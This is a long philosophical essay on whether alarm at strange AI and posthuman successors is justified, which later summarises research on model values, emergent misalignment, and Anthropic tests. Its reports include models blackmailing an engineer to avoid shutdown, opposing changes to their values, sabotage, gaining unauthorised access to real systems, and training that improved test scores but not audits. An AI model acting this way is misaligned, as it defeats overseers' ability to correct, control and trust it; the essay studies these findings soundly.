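Bostrom also argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. This is a further difficulty for the realist, because a sand-counting AI that discovered the moral truth would still have a reason to keep counting. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose final goals include becoming compassionate. The realist's hope is therefore much more plausible for an AI that already wants to do what is right than for a very clever one built to do something else.

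Soares goes further and doubts that a discovered standard would matter even to us. If explorers found a planet where the sand happened to spell out a complete system of values in Morse code, nobody would have a reason to adopt it just because it was there. A realist can answer that moral truth differs from such a message because a person who understands it sees a reason to act. If so, Soares's example shows only that we would need to see the reason for ourselves before changing our values.

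Realism therefore makes alarm more serious but less certain. If an AI can't recognize moral reasons, the future it creates could be bad in the strongest sense, however much its inhabitants liked it. If it understands those reasons better than we do, our horror is weak evidence against that future. A person who relies on their own reflective values doesn't have to defer to the AI, but they may not know what they would value after long reflection, and other people might reach different conclusions. Their alarm gives people who would share those values a reason to act, but may give no reason to anyone else.

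### Standards that very different minds could share

People who disagree about the best use of the universe can still agree that nobody should murder them. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI risk often conflate the fear of a murderous takeover with the fear that AIs will come to control most of the future and fill it with things humans consider worthless.

To separate the two fears, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding and cooperative, and they spend their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. In a liberal society this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Now suppose they are also smarter and harder-working than everyone else. They become the most powerful group on Earth through fair trade and honest persuasion, and eventually they turn most of the reachable galaxies into paperclips. Everyone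 else keeps their rights and has ample room to live as they like.

Carlsmith would still call this a "catastrophic waste of potential", but he thinks it differs morally from conquest. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty territory, and a murderous takeover to an invasion. People may use force against an invader that they may not use against a rival who follows the rules. Thin standards, such as not killing, obtaining consent and not causing suffering, therefore support intense alarm at a violent takeover and strong measures to prevent it, but very little alarm at a peaceful future that is merely odd or dull. For the beings in the opening case, the main question would be whether anyone was killed or forced along the way.

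These standards are not universal either. Yudkowsky's paperclip-making AI would break all of them, and in theory a utilitarian would too, if they could use the atoms in human bodies to produce more happiness. But agents with very different goals can have practical reasons to accept them, because agents with secure boundaries use fewer resources on fighting. Those reasons, like the legal incentives Hanson relies on, weaken once one side holds most of the power, and the weaker side then depends on the stronger side's ethics.

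Even a very small amount of such ethics might keep people alive. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that AIs might too. An AI that cared only a little could leave humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources with almost no effect on its other plans. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

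Soares doubts that the beneficiaries of such slight concern would welcome the form it took. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could turn the fish into beings who understood friendship, which the fish might not want. Christiano answers that most people trying to help a creature would notice if it hated their help, and would try something else. This seems right about ordinary kindness, which includes some respect for what others choose. It is much harder to say whether an AI's concern would include that respect. Even if it did, Christiano's argument would answer only one of Carlsmith's two fears, because it offers some hope of survival but none for the distant galaxies.

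### The norm behind the accusation

Critics who call alarm a prejudice are also making a value judgement, that people should be tolerant of unfamiliar minds or impartial between their own kind and others. If they believe this norm binds every possible mind, even an AI that cares only about paperclips and has no use for tolerance, they need the kind of standard that premise 4 says nobody has established. If they base the norm on values that they and their audience happen to hold, they are doing what premise 3 forbids.

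Yudkowsky thinks that people who try to rise above human values usually give up only the most obviously human ones. When they picture a future free of human prejudice, they imagine strange civilisations full of conscious beings who learn, choose and enjoy themselves. They seldom imagine a universe of paperclips with nobody in it. Soares adds that tolerance does not require indifference. If an alien empire were about to exterminate a gentler species, a tolerant person would care about both, but would not care less about the victims as a compromise with the empire.

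Critics can't claim to be neutral after this reply, but they can still make the more modest charge that people who are alarmed about AI believe in tolerance and fail to practise it. That charge doesn't depend on a universal norm, and it has some force against one of Yudkowsky's own proposals. In 2004 he suggested that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He wanted the AI to consult all of humanity, not just its programmers, partly because he thought anything else would be unfair.

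Carlsmith asks why fairness should stop there. Suppose people by then already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally and whose values differ from ours. Excluding them for not being human would be favouritism towards our own species. If we excluded them because their influence would make the future worse by our standards, the same reasoning would justify excluding many humans, perhaps everyone except the programmers. Carlsmith would not tolerate AIs that wanted to murder people, keep slaves or torture anyone in private, but he thinks peaceful AIs that only want to make paperclips in their own backyards should probably have a say.

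## Can people now judge beings unlike any they have met?

Carlsmith can say how people should treat AIs that want paperclips because he imagined those AIs and knows what they want. People who met real posthumans might have no idea what the posthumans wanted, or whether "wanting" was the right word. The philosopher David Roden thinks nobody can evaluate such beings before some of them exist, and concludes that people have an interest in bringing them about.

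### Descendants that leave the human system

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes his position, speculative posthumanism, as the claim that a technological process started by humans could produce powerful nonhuman agents. This is a claim about what is possible, and it does not imply that such agents would be better or worse than people. Transhumanists, by contrast, recommend enhancement. In a 2015 article for the IEET, the philosopher John Danaher writes that they usually want to improve attributes people already prize, such as rationality and autonomy. Roden thinks technology might eliminate these attributes.

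He therefore has to explain what would make a posthuman no longer human. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) does this without appealing to a human essence, a set of properties that no human can lack. Its explanation is similar to the way biologists can explain how species arise, by describing how populations split from one another. An explanation based on essence would let people evaluate each kind of posthuman in advance by asking which part of the essence it had lost. For example, if humans are essentially moral persons, posthumans who were not persons would have lost something of great importance.

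The future beings would split from a population called the "Wide Human", which consists of people and the technical and social systems they depend on, such as languages, legal codes, cities and computer networks. For instance, people can calculate with very large numbers only because they have learned written numerals and routines like long division. The systems in turn need people to run and maintain them. A toothbrush and a pet pig both belong to the Wide Human because they depend on it and contribute to it.

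According to the disconnection thesis, a posthuman is a descendant of the Wide Human that has come to act outside it because of technical change, or a descendant of such a being. "Descendant" covers artificial intelligences, uploads and synthetic organisms as well as children. Roden compares posthumans to animals that have gone feral. A posthuman must also be an agent, which for Roden requires at least some ability to maintain itself by using its surroundings, so an abandoned phone does not qualify. In 2013 he also excluded existing AI systems, since people had to build, maintain and power them.

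Posthumans need not be strange under this definition. A colony of self-sufficient robots with ordinary human tastes would count as posthuman. The beings in the opening case might not, if the whole of civilisation had changed along with them. In *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* (2014), the essayist Rick Searle doubts that separation is the most likely route to strangeness. Animals on isolated islands can quickly become very different from their relatives elsewhere, but technology now develops all over the world at once. Searle expects the most radical changes to come from inside the Wide Human, which has far more resources than any breakaway group. If he is right, people may find their descendants too strange to judge even if no disconnection has occurred. Roden conceded in 2018 that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred.

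### Must every thinker give reasons?

Posthumans could not be wholly alien if every thinker had to share certain features with us, and Robert Brandom's philosophy suggests what those features might be. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) credits Immanuel Kant with the idea that judging and acting differ from what simpler creatures do because people are responsible for their judgements and actions. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but a person who calls a thing red is also committed to its being coloured, and others may ask for reasons or object that it is really orange. This view, called normativism about agency, concerns what thinking and acting are, so a person can accept it without accepting moral realism.

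The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that thinking requires language. He held that a creature can believe something only if it understands that beliefs can be false, and that it can understand this only by comparing its beliefs with those of others in a common language. Suppose a dog's master is also the president of the bank. We say the dog knows its master is home, but does it know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such a question about a creature that cannot speak.

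If views like these are correct, people can work out some features of posthumans in advance. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, calls this "bounded" posthumanism. Posthumans might have peculiar bodies and stranger habits, but if they were agents, they would belong to communities whose members gave and assessed reasons under shared norms.

Roden objects that Brandom cannot explain where the norms come from. Brandom denies that norms exist independently of what people do, so a community's behaviour has to determine which norms it follows. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus" rule, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. How she would answer with larger numbers does not settle which rule she follows, because people are sometimes disposed to make mistakes.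 Brandom accepts this and adds that a norm exists when members of a community treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect, for instance by punishing the incorrect ones.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replies that punishment is just as ambiguous. Suppose Emma, who has no language yet, kicks John when he points at something and says "That's red". Her kick is consistent with any number of rules John might have broken. If she had one particular rule in mind, she already had the kind of thought that norms were supposed to explain. Brandom's defenders could say that a practice follows a norm if a competent interpreter would describe it that way. But then they must explain what makes someone a competent interpreter, and Roden thinks they can only point to how humans happen to interpret one another. We could learn little from that about what every possible agent must be like.

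The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) offers a better defence by arguing that norms need only be determinate enough. What people do, what they would do in other circumstances and how they correct one another each rule out some interpretations, even if more than one always remains. Judges work with norms of this kind, since earlier cases exclude many rulings without settling every new case. Each judge makes the law clearer by finding a principle that fits the earlier decisions. This makes it plausible that shared norms could emerge gradually from behaviour, though it leaves open how much agreement is enough to turn behaviour into thought.

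To limit what posthumans could be, however, Brandom's defenders would also have to show that there is no other way to be an agent. An account of how human thought arose could be correct without showing that. Roden's example of another way is a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change its own structure in as fine detail as it likes without losing the ability to make further changes. Roden assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but cannot be inferred from them. If so, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next change, and the ideas of belief and desire would be useless both to it and to us in trying to understand it. Roden admits that nothing very hyperplastic may be possible in a world like ours. The example therefore does not prove that wholly alien agents could exist, though Brandom has not ruled them out.

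Defenders of Brandom might answer that such a thing would not be an agent in the full sense. They can use the word that way, but a being that was not an agent in that sense could still be powerful enough to transform or destroy the world.

Even a bounded future might be very strange. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) draws on Brandom's work to argue that reason is a social and linguistic system that could operate in "entirely alien" bodies. Other animals' thinking is suited to particular kinds of problem, but nothing in principle limits what people can infer from a sentence. For example, humans evolved to estimate weights on Earth, but once they had defined mass by its relation to force and acceleration, they could reason about weight under other gravity. If the beings in the opening case reason this way, people might be able to extend their own language to include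 words for those beings' pursuits.

People would then be much better able to judge them, but might be horrified by what they learned, since fluent reasoners could still care only about paperclips. Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly observes that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, since morality also involves motivation and emotion.

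### An argument for making posthumans

If nobody can set limits in advance on what posthumans might be like, people who develop powerful technologies face what Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, calls the posthuman impasse, an obligation to "evaluate the unevaluable". Transhumanists cannot responsibly ignore posthumans whom their policies might help to create, yet they seem unable to evaluate them. The way out that Roden proposed in 2013 runs roughly as follows.

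1. Present technical activity might lead to posthumans, so people have an interest in evaluating them.
2. Nobody can evaluate posthumans before any exist.
3. Once some exist, people may be able to evaluate them, especially people who have become partly posthuman themselves.
4. So people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

Roden supports the second step by arguing that posthumans would result from a long process whose outcome nobody can infer from its beginning. In the nineteenth century, nobody could have predicted that the logic developed by George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to programming languages and transform the world. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts. But people can often predict some of an invention's effects even when they cannot predict most of them. The builders of the first atomic bombs knew that a bomb would destroy a city,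 though they could not foresee the politics of the next fifty years.

People are also unlikely to learn what they need to know by making posthumans. The disconnection thesis covers uploads, machines, engineered animals and things nobody has yet thought of, so meeting one kind might teach people very little about the others. A hyperplastic agent would be as hard to understand after its creation as before. Roden replies that strange posthumans need not be permanently unintelligible, because the technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways. That might work, but only if the posthumans and their contemporaries had a reason to create these intermediaries and enough time to do so.

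The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because having an interest in something does not oblige people to pursue it. Military planners have an interest in knowing how a nuclear war would go, but this gives them almost no reason to start one. People also want to evaluate posthumans largely to decide whether to create them, but if they create posthumans in order to evaluate them, they have already made that decision. Roden acknowledged this difficulty in 2018, when he wrote that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation".

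Roden could answer that posthumans may appear whatever people decide. Raus takes *Posthuman Life* to show that people are likely to identify the dangerous technologies too late, and may recognise a decisive change only after it has happened. That would be a reason to investigate small changes deliberately before somebody makes a large one by accident. In the 2010 paper, Roden asks for little more than this, since he says that people can begin to judge the posthuman by becoming "just a little posthuman". His examples include testing enhancement technologies, making cybernetic art and writing fiction. Such experiments are fairly safe, but most would reveal little about beings radically unlike us.

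A more radical experiment might be impossible to undo. Suppose that a new kind of being is equally likely to make the world 100 units better or 100 units worse. If people could reverse a bad result without any loss, the experiment would be worth 50 on average, because they would keep the good result and cancel the bad one. If they could not reverse it, the experiment would be worth nothing on average. Roden defines posthumans as acting outside the human system, so people might well be unable to stop them. He also concedes that some disconnections could quickly kill every human, and nobody would then be left to carry out the evaluation.

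Roden considers the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something dangerous. He argues that the strictest version defeats itself because every decision about technology, including giving one up, has uncertain effects. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm before anyone restricts an activity. But evidence that a technology could produce a bad disconnection will not exist until the technology is nearly capable of producing one, so people have to develop it that far to find the evidence. Even if this is right, it only gives people a reason to develop a technology far enough to examine it, and then to examine it before they do anything irreversible.

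If people know nothing about posthuman lives, they also have no grounds for optimism, because they have no more reason to expect those lives to be wonderful than terrible. Raus quotes Roden's remark that what looks like a moral danger from our side "could be an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being". That is possible, but an apparent opportunity could just as easily turn out to be dangerous.

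Searle makes a different objection, that speculative posthumanism gives no clear guidance on how to regulate against existential risks, which would very probably end posthuman futures as well as human ones. Roden could accept much of this without changing his theory. Anyone who wants to find out what posthumans are like has a reason to prevent an engineered plague that would kill all the people who might make or become them. But Roden's theory gives no way to weigh that reason against his interest in disconnection when the same technology might cause either the plague or a disconnection. Searle also worries about where posthumans would come from. The parts of the Wide Human with the most resources are engaged in military and corporate competition, and he fears that anything strange that emerged from them would be terrifying.

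### Choosing an experience nobody can imagine

People face a similar difficulty in some decisions about their own lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. One of her main examples is becoming a parent. People cannot decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like, because they have never felt that kind of attachment and their preferences may change once they do. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates the point with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Humans cannot know what vampires' experiences are like, so they cannot compare the value of those experiences with the value of remaining human.

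Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to radical enhancement. Someone thinking about having children can at least talk to parents, and a would-be astronaut can read about the "overview effect", the awe and connection that many people report after seeing the Earth from space. But nobody has had an IQ of 500 or merged with a group mind, so nobody can describe what either is like. They conclude that in some cases a person cannot rationally choose enhancement on the basis of what it would be like, though they do not think governments should ban it for that reason.

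They suggest that it may be easier to choose rationally to stay as one is, because people know what their present lives are like and how much they value them. This gives an individual a reason to feel comfortable about refusing to change, but it does not show that refusing is the better choice, because nobody can rank two options after seeing only one.

Others doubt that these choices pose a special problem. Ruth Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that standard theories of rational choice can handle decisions that lead to a transforming experience later on. People can consider much besides how an experience will feel. Before anyone had left the Earth, nobody could have described the overview effect, but engineers knew that astronauts would need air. A person deciding whether to join a group mind could ask whether the procedure was safe, whether they could leave and what would happen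 to their children.

Paul's own solution is that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like. This is close to Roden's reason for making posthumans. It may be a good reason for one adult who risks only their own future, but making posthumans imposes the discovery on others. The new beings cannot consent to their own creation, and billions of people who never wanted to find out would have to live with the result.

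### What people can judge from outside

Roden discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade with one another too fast for any conscious person to keep up. Their system, "Economics 2.0", replaces human society and grinds up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Roden points out that Stross can decide that this future is bad because he wrote it, while people who encountered real posthumans would have to find out whether their future was bad.

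In the opening case, too, we are told that the future beings are healthy and happy, which someone who actually met them would not know. We judge that other animals are in pain partly because they have nervous systems like ours and behave as we do when we are hurt. Posthumans might resemble us in neither way. They might not even have selves. Roden mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that a swarm of separate units could have experiences that belonged to no one in particular. Such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse, and it would then be unclear what it would mean to ask whether its life was good.

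People know what pain and death are like for human beings, so they can judge how posthumans treat humans without understanding the posthumans' inner lives. In *Accelerando*, the inhabitants of the planets could know that Economics 2.0 was killing them without understanding how it worked. Roden warns against assuming that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. Even if he is right, it would not follow that anyone may kill the humans to bring about the posthuman world.

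Designers can also judge some posthumans in advance, because they choose what to build. Searle thinks people should use the moral lessons of their own history, and that any posthumans they create should suffer less than humans do. This rule would immediately prohibit some projects, such as copying a human brain and increasing the copy's capacity for pain to make it work harder. But nobody could apply it to a mind whose feelings left no recognisable sign.

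Judgements of this kind are mostly about harm, and they leave a lot undecided. Suppose a swarm of posthuman machines left for another star and hurt nobody on the way. People on Earth could say it had treated them well, but they might still be unable to tell whether its experiences were blissful or wretched, or whether it had any.

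## Should we expect the worst of future minds until shown otherwise?

People may have to decide whether to build another swarm of machines without knowing whether the first is blissful or wretched, and so will have to make some assumption. Many people who are alarmed about the future would assume the worst. Judging whether they are right requires distinguishing the measure, which is whatever makes a future being's existence good or bad, from the default, which is what people should assume about the being before they have evidence.

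Pessimism can be a default for future minds, but it can't be the measure we judge them by, because anyone who expects the worst must already have a standard by which some outcomes are worse than others. Similarly, a forager can sensibly assume that an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous, but the assumption means nothing without some idea of what poison does. David Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a harm may look like an exception, but that conclusion comes from applying a standard based on pain and pleasure.

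A person can accept many kinds of future minds as good and still expect bad ones until shown otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would welcome many strange beings but do not expect present methods of building AI to produce them. Critics who accuse them of wanting the future to look human are confusing what they expect with what they would value. There is a real disagreement over whether they underestimate the chance of good successors, and evidence could help to settle it.

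### Five candidate measures

The measures people have proposed give different results for the same beings. Three examples are the strange, happy beings of the opening case, a human empire that has families and music like ours but lives by conquest and slavery, and a civilisation of machines that feel nothing, harm nobody and say they are satisfied.

| Measure | Opening case | Cruel human empire | Unfeeling, peaceful machines |
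|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to us | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Welfare | Good | Good for the rulers, bad for the slaves | Probably neither |
| Our approval after reflection | Unclear | Bad | Probably little value |
| The beings' own judgement | Probably good | Rulers and slaves disagree | Good, if their reports count |
| Peaceful conduct | Depends on how they replaced us | Bad | Good |

Likeness to us is the worst test, because it ranks the slave empire above everyone else. It is more useful as evidence of welfare, as when people judge whether other animals are in pain.

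Welfare is how well a life goes for whoever is living it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. If it is pleasant experience or getting what one wants, a contented maker of paperclips is doing well. If it requires particular goods such as knowledge and friendship, the paperclip maker may be missing a great deal. The unfeeling machines are another hard case, since they have no experiences but may, in some sense, get what they want.

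Letting future beings judge their own lives avoids imposing human tastes on them, and they may know things about their lives that no outsider could. But a designer could create servants who were satisfied with any treatment, and developers can train a language model to report contentment or misery regardless of what it feels, if anything. So a being's testimony is good evidence only if its makers did not choose in advance what it would say.

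Outsiders can check whether a being behaves peacefully more easily than they can check its inner states. But peaceful behavior, like that of the swarm that leaves for another star, does not show whether the being's own existence is good.

Our approval after reflection is a different sort of candidate, because people approve of things for reasons. Someone reflecting on the opening case would ask whether the beings are really happy, whether they are kind, and whether anything irreplaceable has been lost. So reflection is a way of choosing and weighing measures, and people may weigh them differently.

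The most defensible approach is to judge whether existence is good for a being by its welfare, and whether its arrival is good for others by its conduct. People can then reflect on how to weigh these against each other and against things like knowledge or beauty. Strangeness does not count against a being on any of these grounds. At most, it affects what people should assume before they know how the being fares or behaves, because they may have less reason to expect a strange being to be happy or peaceful.

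### Why assume the worst?

One reason to expect the worst is that most possible minds would lack some of what we value. Suppose a good future requires its inhabitants to have ten features, such as consciousness, sympathy and curiosity, and a mind can have or lack each one independently. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations includes all ten. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not rule out the other 1,023. Even John David Pressman, who thinks each of the six traits he considers is likely, puts the chance of a good outcome at about one third.

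The other reason is competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom questions whether evolution will keep producing more valuable forms of life just because it led from microbes to people. Any observers intelligent enough to study their own history will find that it led to intelligent observers, even if nearly every other planet produced none. Past success is therefore weak evidence of a reliable upward trend.

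Bostrom then describes two ways in which evolution could go badly for us. One involves uploaded minds that can replace parts of themselves. An upload that is poor at arithmetic or negotiation might buy a specialised module that does these things better. As the market grows, it becomes efficient to buy more and more functions, until only a network of modules exchanging results remains. If consciousness depended on how the mind was originally organised, it would disappear without anybody deciding to abolish it. The economy could keep growing and producing marvellous technology with nobody left to benefit.

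In the second scenario, which Bostrom had sketched in 2002, agents with hobbies lose out to agents that only work. The 2004 essay adds an explanation of why humans have hobbies. Dancing, humour, art and conversation may have evolved partly as displays of health and cleverness to potential mates and allies, because they are hard to fake. Future agents may have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting others inspect their code or test a copy of them. The displays would then waste resources, and competition would favour agents that gave them up.

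Bostrom offers these as possibilities to guard against, not predictions. Both require competition so fierce that small inefficiencies matter, and neither would happen if the agents could agree to restrain that competition. The outsourcing scenario also assumes that an efficient mind can do without consciousness, and nobody knows whether that is true. If consciousness comes with abilities that competitors need, competition would preserve it, much as Robin Hanson expects competition to preserve love and laughter.

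### Successors are not drawn at random

Even if most possible minds would be bad, that supports pessimism about future minds only if they resemble a random sample of the possible ones. Most possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but library books rarely are, because people wrote them. Most possible sequences of DNA would not produce a living animal, yet babies inherit their DNA from their parents, and most are healthy. Future beings will also be shaped by their history, since some will descend from us and others will learn from our records or inherit designs that people chose.

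This is a strong reply to the counting argument. If each successor had an independent 95 per cent chance of inheriting each of ten features, its chance of inheriting all ten would be about 60 per cent instead of one in 1,024. But that chance falls quickly as inheritance becomes less reliable. With a 90 per cent chance for each feature, it would be only about 35 per cent.

But even if future minds share our origins and begin much like us, competition could still change them. Hanson's "mind children" could also start out with our worst traits and without our best. We therefore need to know which traits successors acquire and how firmly they keep them. The best available evidence comes from language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of mostly human text before developers train them further.

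### What values do language models have?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences that models express form a consistent pattern. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". Because a model might favour whichever option came first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

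They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent did. The researchers could also fit a utility function to the choices, which gives each outcome a number so that the model usually picks the outcome with the higher one. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

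More capable models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies built them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this similarity comes from training on much of the same data. Minds drawn at random from the space of possible values would not agree like this, so the finding is evidence against the simplest version of the counting argument.

The values the models shared were less comforting. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by coercion, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

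The exchange rates are the least secure of these results, because the researchers inferred them from fitted curves rather than asking GPT-4o directly whether it would let ten Americans die. On those curves, going from 10 lives to 100 adds no more value than going from 1 to 10. Few people would defend that as an ethical principle, and the model had to answer with a single letter, so its answers may not reflect a considered view. The findings on coherence are more robust, but a mind can be consistent and still have terrible values.

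### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A mind's values also need to survive further training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little more) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Afterwards it sometimes recommended crimes and praised dictators when asked about things other than code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

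OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every field produced broad misbehaviour. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

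They then searched inside the model for patterns of activity that had become stronger. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour from a model trained on insecure code.

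Nadaf found that a similar structure exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf compared the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on identical text when it was told that the speaker was reckless and when it was told that the speaker was cautious. Blocking the resulting pattern during later training reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, the study covers only one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The study also did not reproduce Betley's comparison with the security course. Models trained on the educational version misbehaved in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on the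 plain insecure code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow training helps to predict how well it will behave afterwards. Together, these results suggest that the bad training mostly brings out a character the model can already play. A reckless adviser who recommends bank robbery is a recognisable human type that appears often in the writing models are trained on. The results therefore support the view that successors are not random draws, but that view is not enough to make anyone confident about how they will behave, because the human characters they learn from include reckless ones.

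Newer models may be harder to corrupt. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They measured the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that went from misbehaving in 50 per cent of its answers to 75 per cent would score 0.5. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

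| Model | Average score | Score for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two most recent models had the lowest scores. But Gemma-4 became much more deceptive while its average hardly moved, so a low average doesn't rule out a serious change. Qwen3.8 barely changed, perhaps because it has an unusual design and the training method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since the model also became worse at ordinary tasks. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and found no clear relation between model size and score.

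### Can developers teach better values?

If the effects of bad training can spread so widely, the effects of good training might too. Anthropic found that its models, and those of other companies, sometimes did terrible things in tests with fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies on older Claude models.

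Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice took much less data. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests.

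Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came mainly from expectations the models had absorbed from ordinary text. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AIs often goes. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

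If models learn how AIs behave partly from stories in which AIs turn on their makers, people who write down their fears may make those fears slightly more likely to come true. This is a reason to write about good successors too, while still describing the dangers, since developers can only correct faults they know about.

In the same study, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the model's test results but not its results on separate audits. Anyone who saw only the test results would have thought the model much safer than it was. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, trained models against ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations, and found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. The result is impressive, but the improvements are on benchmarks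 chosen as targets, so it needs the same kind of separate audit.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026). Kutasov's results are compatible with this, since they include a method that carried over to new situations and one that did not.

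Misbehaviour has also occurred outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company blames its own security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are common in people, but they are more dangerous in a system that can work faster than people and run in many copies.

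In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human, but would probably pick Claude. Yet he remains very worried about future systems. These views are consistent, because good behaviour in a model that people can supervise is limited evidence of how a much more capable model would behave when they can't supervise it.

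### A default that evidence can change

The experiments support different defaults for different successors. Expecting the worst would be reasonable for a mind selected only for power and made without any human material, but odd for our own great-grandchildren. AI systems trained on human writing fall somewhere between these. People should expect such systems to have recognisable values, including some bad ones, and should be unsure how those values will hold up in new situations. The experiments test what models choose and how they act, but none measures welfare, so they barely change the default about consciousness.

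A default matters less as evidence accumulates, if the evidence is informative. Suppose that good successors pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and bad ones pass it 30 per cent of the time. A pessimist who starts with a 10 per cent chance that the successors are good should raise it to 25 per cent after one pass, and to 75 per cent after passes on three independent tests of this kind. An optimist who starts at 60 per cent should go to 82 and then to 98 per cent, which narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 23.

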